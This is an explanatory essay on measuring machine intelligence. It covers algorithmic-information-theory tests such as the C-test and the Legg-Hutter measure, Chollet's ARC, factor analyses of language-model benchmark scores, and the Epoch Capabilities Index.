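Algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science, makes it possible in principle to define tests of intelligence without starting from humans. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A typical random string of the same length has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program must contain practically the whole string.

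No program can compute K for every string. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the program's running time:

Kt(x) = min [ length of p + log(running time of p) ], over all programs p that print x

With base-2 logarithms, a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps counts as 20 (10 for its length plus 10 for its running time). Because longer running times raise this total, a search for the best program can stop after a finite time.

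In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built the C-test on this idea. Test-takers continue a series of letters, much as in part of an IQ test, but each series has a calculated complexity, k. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives some examples. The series a, d, g, j has k = 9 and continues with m, because each letter is three after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has k = 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between the alphabet backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and every second letter forwards (a, c, e, g).

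A series also needs one right answer. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. The C-test includes only series whose simplest explanation has no alternative of similar complexity, so 10 is correct because it follows from the simplest explanation, not merely because most people choose it.

The items ranged from k = 7 to k = 14, because easier ones looked trivial to the designers and harder ones were very difficult. People's results correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test, so the mathematically based test apparently measured something that psychologists had found by experience.

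The undergraduate's program later did slightly better than humans on the C-test as well, and it solved some items with a high k. The complexity values were still correct, because they measure how hard a series is for a solver that has to search through all possible programs, whereas this solver had the common kinds of pattern built in. A test with only one kind of task is vulnerable to that shortcut, however carefully its items are graded.

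### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence that covers every kind of task. They start from the informal definition that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so nobody has to explain the task to it in words, just as animal trainers use food instead of explanations.

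The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the environment's complexity. The formula has the same form as an ordinary benchmark average, except that it includes every computable task and sets the weights by complexity, with each additional bit halving the weight.

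Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. An agent that expects simple rules should then do well on average.

A toy example with three environments shows how the formula works. In the first, the agent presses "up" or "down" ten times and earns 0.1 for each "up". In the second, it earns 0.1 each time it switches buttons, so the first press earns nothing. The third is a game of chess against a strong opponent, where a win earns 1. The complexities in the table are invented, and a real chess program would be far longer.

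| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of simple learner | Reward of chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "up" | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 |

The simple learner begins with "down", repeats any press that earned a reward and switches after any press that did not. In the first environment it switches once and then earns 0.1 nine times. In the second it is right every other time, because repeating a successful press is exactly the wrong thing to do. The chess program can only play chess. The totals are

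Simple learner: 0.9/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.128

Chess program: 1/4,096 = 0.0002

The learner scores over 500 times as much, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards. If the learner also recorded its previous press, it could discover the alternating rule and earn nearly 0.9 in the second environment. In Legg and Hutter's examples, too, adding memory or foresight generally raises the score.

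AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible Υ by definition. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but it gives the scale an upper limit that doesn't depend on humans.

### The anytime test

Nobody can administer the Legg-Hutter measure as it stands, because it requires infinitely many environments and depends on complexities that no one can compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg co-wrote, treats it as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the measure into a test that an examiner could finish.

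The first step was to restrict the test environments. Many random environments are useless for testing because one early action can lead to a state where the rewards stay high or low whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent's actions must therefore keep affecting its rewards throughout the test, and the environment must react immediately so that a short session provides enough information about the agent.

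The environments also have to be balanced. In the toy case above, an agent that pressed buttons at random would earn 0.5 in the first environment, which would count as some intelligence. In a balanced environment, rewards run from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected reward is 0. Scores from different environments then have a common zero and can be averaged.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure of complexity and gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does. In that formula, an environment 20 bits more complex than another gets about a millionth of the weight, so performance in complex environments hardly affects the total score.

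The largest change is that the test adapts its complexity to the examinee's performance. The examiner doesn't know whether the examinee is a worm or a superintelligence, so any fixed set of tasks would probably be far too easy or far too hard. The test also has to suit very slow and very fast systems, and the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. This is why it is called an "anytime" test. Computerised exams for people already choose the next question according to earlier answers, but they rely on difficulties estimated from previous candidates, whereas this test requires the difficulty to be known in advance.

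### The trial with humans

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation.

Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in a repeating sequence. Good left positive rewards where it went and Evil left negative ones. The examinee could see every cell and both figures, but had to find out which figure was Good and how each one moved. The figures were shown as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given people a hint that an algorithm could not use. A full test had seven environments and 350 moves.

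On a scale from −1 to 1, people earned an average of 0.237 per move and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 20 people, the lack of significance alone would not show that the two performed alike. But the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.05 for the human average minus Q-learning's, so a large human advantage on this test is unlikely.

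Insa-Cabrera and colleagues consider Q-learning not very intelligent. Because their test did not separate it from people, they concluded that the test had failed as a universal measure, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university researcher.

The comparison favoured the algorithm, because the team had chosen the algorithm's two settings after testing 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions with environments of the same kind, while the people had no practice. But if adjusting two numbers is enough to match people, the test has the same weakness as the IQ tests it was meant to replace.

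One part of the theory did hold up. Rewards fell as the estimated complexity of the figures' movements rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. A difficulty scale that didn't use human results therefore moderately predicted how well both would score.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the problem was how they had sampled the environments. Random sampling that favours simplicity mostly produces simple patterns. Even the complex environments lack things people are good at, such as rich interaction, carrying knowledge from one task to the next, and cooperating or competing with others. The team next put other agents into the environments. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) compared several learning algorithms as they cooperated and competed with agents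 of different ability. Such an environment becomes harder as the agents in it become more capable, which seldom happens in an environment generated by a short random program.

### Universal psychometrics

The trial ended with a proposal for a new discipline, universal psychometrics. *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines it as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, "with or without universal tests". The discipline therefore doesn't depend on universal tests, which had given a disappointing result in the trial. An examiner who knows that the subject is a human adult can use an IQ test, which is quicker and more precise than a universal test. A universal test is required only when the subject is unknown. The discipline's task is to put the results of these different tests on common scales.

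Universal tests of intelligence are meant for what Hernández-Orallo calls the "machine kingdom", which includes every cognitive system, individual or group, whether artificial, biological or a mixture of both. People, crows, chess programs, doctors who work with language models and swarms of robots all belong to it. Its members are not as alike as those of a biological species, which resemble one another in body and development, because a programmer can produce any behaviour that a computer can generate. A machine's success on one test therefore gives little reason to expect that it will pass another.

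Hernández-Orallo prefers ability-oriented to task-oriented evaluation. An examiner of a general-purpose system wants to predict its performance on tasks that are not in the test, and that requires measuring the underlying ability.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe show how to define an ability without reference to people, by choosing a class of environments. For example, if the agent's actions influence its rewards but not what it observes next, planning doesn't help, so the environment tests only prediction. Mazes and board games could form other classes. Within each class, the examiner can sample tasks at every level of difficulty and find the level where the agent begins to fail.

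Suppose a system solves 95% of the tasks at difficulty 8, half of those at difficulty 11 and 5% of those at difficulty 14. Its ability is 11, the difficulty at which it solves half the tasks, regardless of who else has taken the test. An ordinary benchmark might give the same system about 90% if most of its tasks were of difficulty 8, or about 10% if most were of difficulty 14. Plotting the system's success rate against difficulty gives a curve like the one in item response theory, but here the difficulties are based on the tasks themselves, not on other test-takers' results. If a machine fails at difficulty 8 and succeeds at 14, the scale does not describe what is hard for that machine, and a single ability score would be misleading.

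Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) develops the programme at length. One of its changes is to judge a task's difficulty by its solution, counting a task as hard if even the simplest acceptable way of doing it takes much effort to find. This difficulty can differ from the complexity of the environment. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and the rules of chess fit on a page, yet good play is hard. The later ADeLe scales, from the same school of research, still match a task's demands to a system's abilities but rate the demands by other means.

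### Complexity without a calculator

A measure based on Kolmogorov complexity depends on a quantity that nobody can compute. Legg and Hutter consider this a problem for tests of intelligence, not for the definition. They draw a comparison with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run many tests and accept that they may miss a pattern. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing those tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

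The defence is sound, but a practical test still needs values that can be computed. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's Kt, as in the C-test. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes weights that favour environments a computer can simulate quickly, instead of those with the shortest description. Each substitute changes the weights and therefore what the score measures.

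Cruder substitutes can badly misjudge complexity. In the trial, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the movements of Good and Evil with file-compression software. Such software finds repetitions but misses most other regularities. It would treat the digits of π as practically random, although a short program can print any number of them. An examinee who recognised π would then seem to have solved an enormously complex task.

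### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines provably changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because adding a translation program lets one machine run programs written for another. For a string of a billion bits, a constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters.

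The choice of reference machine matters a great deal for the Legg-Hutter measure, because the complexity is in the exponent. A difference of 11 bits changes a weight by a factor of up to 2,048. In the toy case, suppose the reference machine had a built-in instruction for chess. Chess might then take 1 bit, and the programs for the two button games might lengthen slightly, to 5 and 7 bits. The simple learner would score 0.9/32 + 0.5/128 = 0.032 and the chess program 0.5, which reverses their ranking without any change to either agent.

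Such a machine is contrived, and Legg and Hutter recommend excluding it by choosing a simple one. They expect the choice among simple machines to matter little when the agents are highly capable, but they concede that no one has found an elegant solution. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adopts their suggestion of using the machine with the fewest internal states. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice as "highly nontrivial", citing later work by Jan Leike and Hutter. The weights no longer depend on human culture, but they are still partly arbitrary. The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem, although its readers can at least see each benchmark's weight in a table.

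### Chollet's case for a human standard

Even a perfectly computed score might not measure anything useful. Most short programs describe environments that no one will ever encounter, and an agent could do well in them without being able to read a contract or repair a pump.

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, proposed a rival theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He agrees with Dowe and Hernández-Orallo that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

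Chollet disagrees about the range of tasks. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so an algorithm can be better than others only on some range of problems. Human intelligence also has such a range. People are remarkably good at finding short routes through a set of points on a map but poor at finding the longest route, although the two problems are mathematically similar. Since we have no example of intelligence without a range, Chollet concludes that a test of general AI should use the human range, and that its designers should state which knowledge it assumes.

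François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to assume only the knowledge that developmental psychologists think infants are born with or acquire very early, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Legg and Hutter's paper already provides the basis for a reply. The theorems assume that all environments have equal weight, but the universal measure gives simple environments more weight. With that weighting, some agents are better overall than others, as the learner was better than the chess program in the toy case. The theorems therefore don't rule out a universal measure.

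However, they leave open whether a preference for simplicity picks out the environments that matter. The 2011 trial supports Chollet on this point, because people showed no visible advantage over Q-learning in environments drawn this way. Like a human-centred measure, a universal measure needs some assumption about which environments are likely, and its designers have to justify that assumption.

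Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to IQ tests also applies to Chollet's proposal. A test built around what humans know from birth may disadvantage a machine with different starting knowledge, and its designers may have to keep replacing it as machines catch up. ARC is already in its third version, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved. Like the universal tests, Chollet's proposal uses algorithmic information theory, in his case to define how far a new task differs from those a system has already seen.

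### Beyond the human range

Human performance also becomes a less useful standard as AI improves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose 14 authors include Legg and Hutter, argues that comparison with humans won't usefully distinguish superhuman systems from one another. The paper examines how AI might develop from roughly human-level systems to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large organisations of human experts at nearly everything.

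Comparison with humans cannot rank two systems that both outperform every human expert. Human answers can't serve as the answer key either, because the systems' answers may be better. The AI Index's charts have the same problem because they measure models against a human baseline. Testing directly for superintelligence would be extremely expensive. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and no examiner can hire that many experts for that long.

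They use the Legg-Hutter score to explain what it could mean to go further, but do not propose calculating it for anyone. Under that measure, intelligence forms a continuum, with the human level as one point and AIXI at the end. They hold that a higher level of intelligence means success across a broader range of tasks, and they allow that one could limit the range to tasks of present or future human interest. That limit would answer part of Chollet's objection, but it would require further assumptions about what people will care about.

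The measure is hard to apply to today's models because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without experience, while a trained language model is the product of such an algorithm and a huge amount of text. According to Genewein and colleagues, a fair test would compare AIXI with the model's design and training method, or give AIXI the same training data. A Legg-Hutter score thus measures the ability to learn, whereas most users want to know what a finished model can do.

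Genewein and colleagues discuss several practical ways to test AI beyond the human level. Superhuman chess programs are rated by playing one another, and competitive games could rate other abilities the same way. But these ratings are again population-based, because they depend on the opponents. AI systems could also set tasks for other AI systems, or examiners could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where successes are rare and the signal is slow and noisy. Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems has this drawback, and at first it could not distinguish between most models.

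Another candidate, SuperARC (Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), returns to algorithmic information theory. It generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and tests how well a system can compress and predict them. Its designers can always raise the level, so the test need not saturate at the point where human experts give up. Its method descends from the C-test, on which a small program written for the purpose could match a high score, so high scores on SuperARC need to be checked against such programs too.

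## Looking for a general factor in AI test scores

The tasks in the universal tests came from a definition of intelligence. Psychologists have mostly worked in the opposite direction, giving many people many different tests and looking for patterns in the results. Since 2023, researchers have done the same with language models. If a model's score on one benchmark largely predicts its scores on the others, a single number can describe overall capability fairly well.

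### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests in humans at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor, which Spearman called g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in scores.

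The pattern is robust. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that g helps predict education, job performance and health, and that g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with g from another. Psychologists disagree about what produces the pattern. Spearman saw g as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. In both accounts, g is a cause, and a person with more of it does better at everything.

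Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind has 100 independent small skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 skills, half of those each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is roughly the average correlation between human test scores, yet nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g. According to another theory, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. In both theories g is only a summary, as a price index summarises prices without causing them to rise. Correlations alone cannot show whether g is a common cause, because theories with and without one both predict them.

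### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) looked for common factors in the test scores of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which they believed was the first study of its kind. They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from the benchmark collection HELM. The average correlation between task scores was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and they interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, the basic skill of predicting the next word of a text.

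Eight of the 29 models had gone through instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. These models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain if models differ in only one ability.

However, the sample was small for so many tasks, and the three factors fit the data poorly. They scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, less sensitive to small samples, found similar factors. But the reasoning factor depended heavily on two OpenAI models, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04.

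Ilić and Gignac used far more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. Based on a theory of human intelligence, they had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but they found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

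The factor was stronger than in humans. Ilić and Gignac point out that many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions and that models don't get tired, so chance affects the scores less. This is only part of the explanation, because even the six shortest tests correlated at 0.63. The tests were also very similar. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Three of the knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing.

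Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (what a model has already learned), so they call it "artificial general ability."

### "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on.

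Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, 2025) applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to the main benchmarks, so Burnham called it general capability. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern a colleague recognised as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

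Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. These estimates may make the common pattern look stronger than it is.

Burnham considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. This repeats Spearman's dispute with Thomson, except that the alternative to a common cause is now developers' efforts.

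Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still showed a similar contrast in 2026.

Epoch AI also compared 15 benchmarks two at a time using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Model rankings were therefore almost as similar across categories as within them. Some pairs may have had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

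### Larger samples and newer models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance. They took this mainly as a sign that the standard benchmarks are redundant, and built a new benchmark from three tests that neuropsychologists give to people.

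Across ten models, the new benchmark's total score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but one part of it, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be as high as about 0.7, so the result is at most a hint that standard benchmarks miss some abilities.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify possible structures in advance and test how well each one reproduces the data. They compared six structures on the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The structure they preferred has a general factor, g, and a separate factor, s, for each benchmark. It extends the item response curve to two abilities:

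P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·g + c·s − b)))

Here a and c are the slopes for the two abilities, and P and b have the same meaning as before. If a and c are both 1 and b is 0, a model with g = 2 and s = 0 has the same 88% chance of success as one with g = 0 and s = 2. The benchmark's score alone therefore cannot distinguish a generally capable model from one that is good only at this benchmark.

The evidence for a general factor is stronger than the evidence for this exact structure. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, the preferred structure and two others scored 0.05, compared with 0.06 for a single general factor and 0.09 for six unrelated factors. Flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which questions belong together.

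Ranking the models by g, the general factor, kept the leaderboard's broad order but changed which models were at the very top. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer applied principal component analysis to scores on four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), separately for each period, to see whether the structure had changed over time.

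| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had stopped following a common approach and begun to specialise.

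Four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. To see what chance alone can produce, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four. The 64% is therefore no evidence that the general factor weakened, or even that one still existed.

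The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on samples of eight and seven models respectively. Either specialisation or saturation could explain it. MMLU scores, for example, were close to the maximum by 2024, so chance had more influence on the small differences that remained between models. This lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

To look for trade-offs between abilities, Krakauer subtracted the first component from models' scores on five benchmarks. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. All five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has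 to be below zero on others, which gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The average therefore isn't evidence of a trade-off, though the correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks may still be informative.

### How progress inflates the correlations

The studies used different models, tests and methods, and all three affect the answer.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
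| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component with about 50%, second uncertain |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 benchmarks | First component with 90% |
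| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | General factor plus one for each benchmark |

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which can create a strong correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose older models average 20% on both a translation test and a mathematics test, and newer models average 80%. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher pools equal numbers of old and new models, the correlation between the tests is 0.9, entirely because of the difference between generations.

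Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, because models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Krakauer tested how much release date matters by subtracting a straight-line trend from the scores on each benchmark. The share of variance explained by the first component for the 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Kearns made a similar correction for model size, using 19 sets of tasks from one benchmark, and the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

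Date and size therefore explain only part of the general factor. The rest could still come from something other than a single ability, such as rich developers buying better training data for every subject.

### Abilities that produce no factor

Factor analysis depends on differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them share or all of them lack. Current language models all write grammatical English, so a simple grammar test would give them nearly identical scores, which could not correlate with their scores on other tests. The same would be true of a household task that every robot failed.

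The ADeLe Team, which developed the ADeLe scales, argues in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026) that the number of factors researchers find depends on which generation of models they study. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor is a likely example. Their sample mixed models with and without instruction tuning, and the two groups differed in how well they predicted text. In a later sample where every model has had this training, that difference would disappear, and the factor might too.

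The ADeLe Team also consider it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. But finding one factor doesn't mean that models have only one ability. The number of factors describes how models differ from each other, while jaggedness describes how one model's performance varies between tasks. If every model were much better at Olympiad mathematics than at reading clocks, and newer models were better at both, a single factor would explain the differences between the models, although each model would be very uneven.

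### How tests and methods shape the result

Scores on a narrow set of tests tend to fit a single factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explained 95% of the variance in the scores of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This result is weak evidence of whether the same models would rank similarly on tests of law or translation.

The number of tests matters too. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

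(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance for four tests but only 52% for 27. Even four completely unrelated tests would give 25%. Krakauer's 92% from four benchmarks and Burnham's 50% from a much larger set are therefore not directly comparable with each other or with the human figure. The average correlation is a better basis for comparison because it doesn't automatically change with the number of tests.

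The scale of the scores can also change the number of large factors. When Kearns analysed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tasks. After converting the percentages to the ability units of the logistic curve, Kearns found two large factors, accounting for 41% and 36%, and a smaller one accounting for 14%. A version with the same conversion but no information about the size of the language models gave almost the same split, so the conversion alone was enough to remove the dominant factor. Kearns, however, credits the change to a statistical model that takes size into account.

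Analyzing single questions can give a different result. *JE-IRT* (2025) describes each language model by a list of numbers instead of one ability score, and finds that the differences between models are spread over many dimensions. However, the effective number of dimensions rose when the researchers allowed a longer list, so that number isn't a count of abilities either.

### A stable population and diverse tests

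According to the ADeLe Team, factor analysis can reveal the structure of abilities only if the population is stable, so that a structure found today still holds for the next group, and the tests are diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities. Human abilities have a similar structure across countries and over time, and psychologists spent decades assembling a broad range of tests. But AI developers release new kinds of models every few months, and researchers mostly analyse whatever benchmark results they can find.

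The 2026 studies do not meet the first condition. Krakauer studied the changes in the population directly, but had too few models in each period. Hardy and colleagues had thousands of models, but many were modified copies of a few base models, and their leaderboard covered only open models. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models together, without separating them by generation.

The tests are also not very diverse. The factor analyses in these studies used between four and ten benchmarks, mainly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. None included physical tasks, and Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis of ten benchmarks did not include the picture puzzles that seemed to behave differently. Burnham's earlier analysis covered a wider range, including tests of video and computer use, although the ADeLe Team describe its tests as mostly reasoning and mathematics.

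The ADeLe Team therefore propose defining abilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores. This conclusion favors their own scales, which work that way, but their objection to factor analysis is sound even if their alternative fails.

The shared rise in scores is useful for tracking progress over several years, whatever causes it. It gives some support to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes a single dimension of capability. Predicting how a model will do on a new kind of task is harder, because that depends on the cause. If scores rise together because of an underlying general ability, a model that does well on dozens of benchmarks should also do well on the next one. If they rise together because developers work on many kinds of task at once, the model may do badly on a kind its developer has not worked on. Burnham suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark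 of some unusual ability, to see whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for them.

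## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number for general capability. Epoch AI built it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch AI's own independent product.

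### Linking tests through shared models

A plain average of benchmark scores is fair only if every model has taken the same tests. Developers rarely run new models on tests from 2019, and models from 2023 would score close to zero on many tests from 2026. The index addresses this by using models that have taken both an easier and a harder test to link the two.

Suppose three models have taken the following tests, all with a slope of 1:

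| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | not tested | 88% | 50% |
| New | not tested | not tested | 88% |

On the item response curve, a score of 88% means that a model is 2 units above the test's difficulty, and a score of 50% means that the two are level. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the old model is at 2, and so is the medium test. The middle model and the hard test are then both at 4, and the new model is at 6. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. The curve also gives estimates of missing scores, such as about 12% for the old model on the hard test.

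The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. Without its results, one could raise or lower the hard test's estimated difficulty and the new model's estimated capability together by any amount, and the estimates would fit the scores just as well.

The index applies the item response curve to a model's average score on a whole benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

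Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, Chollet's grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 increases its predicted score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near an ECI of 145, then saturates quickly. At 174, the highest ECI so far, the predicted scores are 91% on WeirdML and almost 100% on ARC-AGI.

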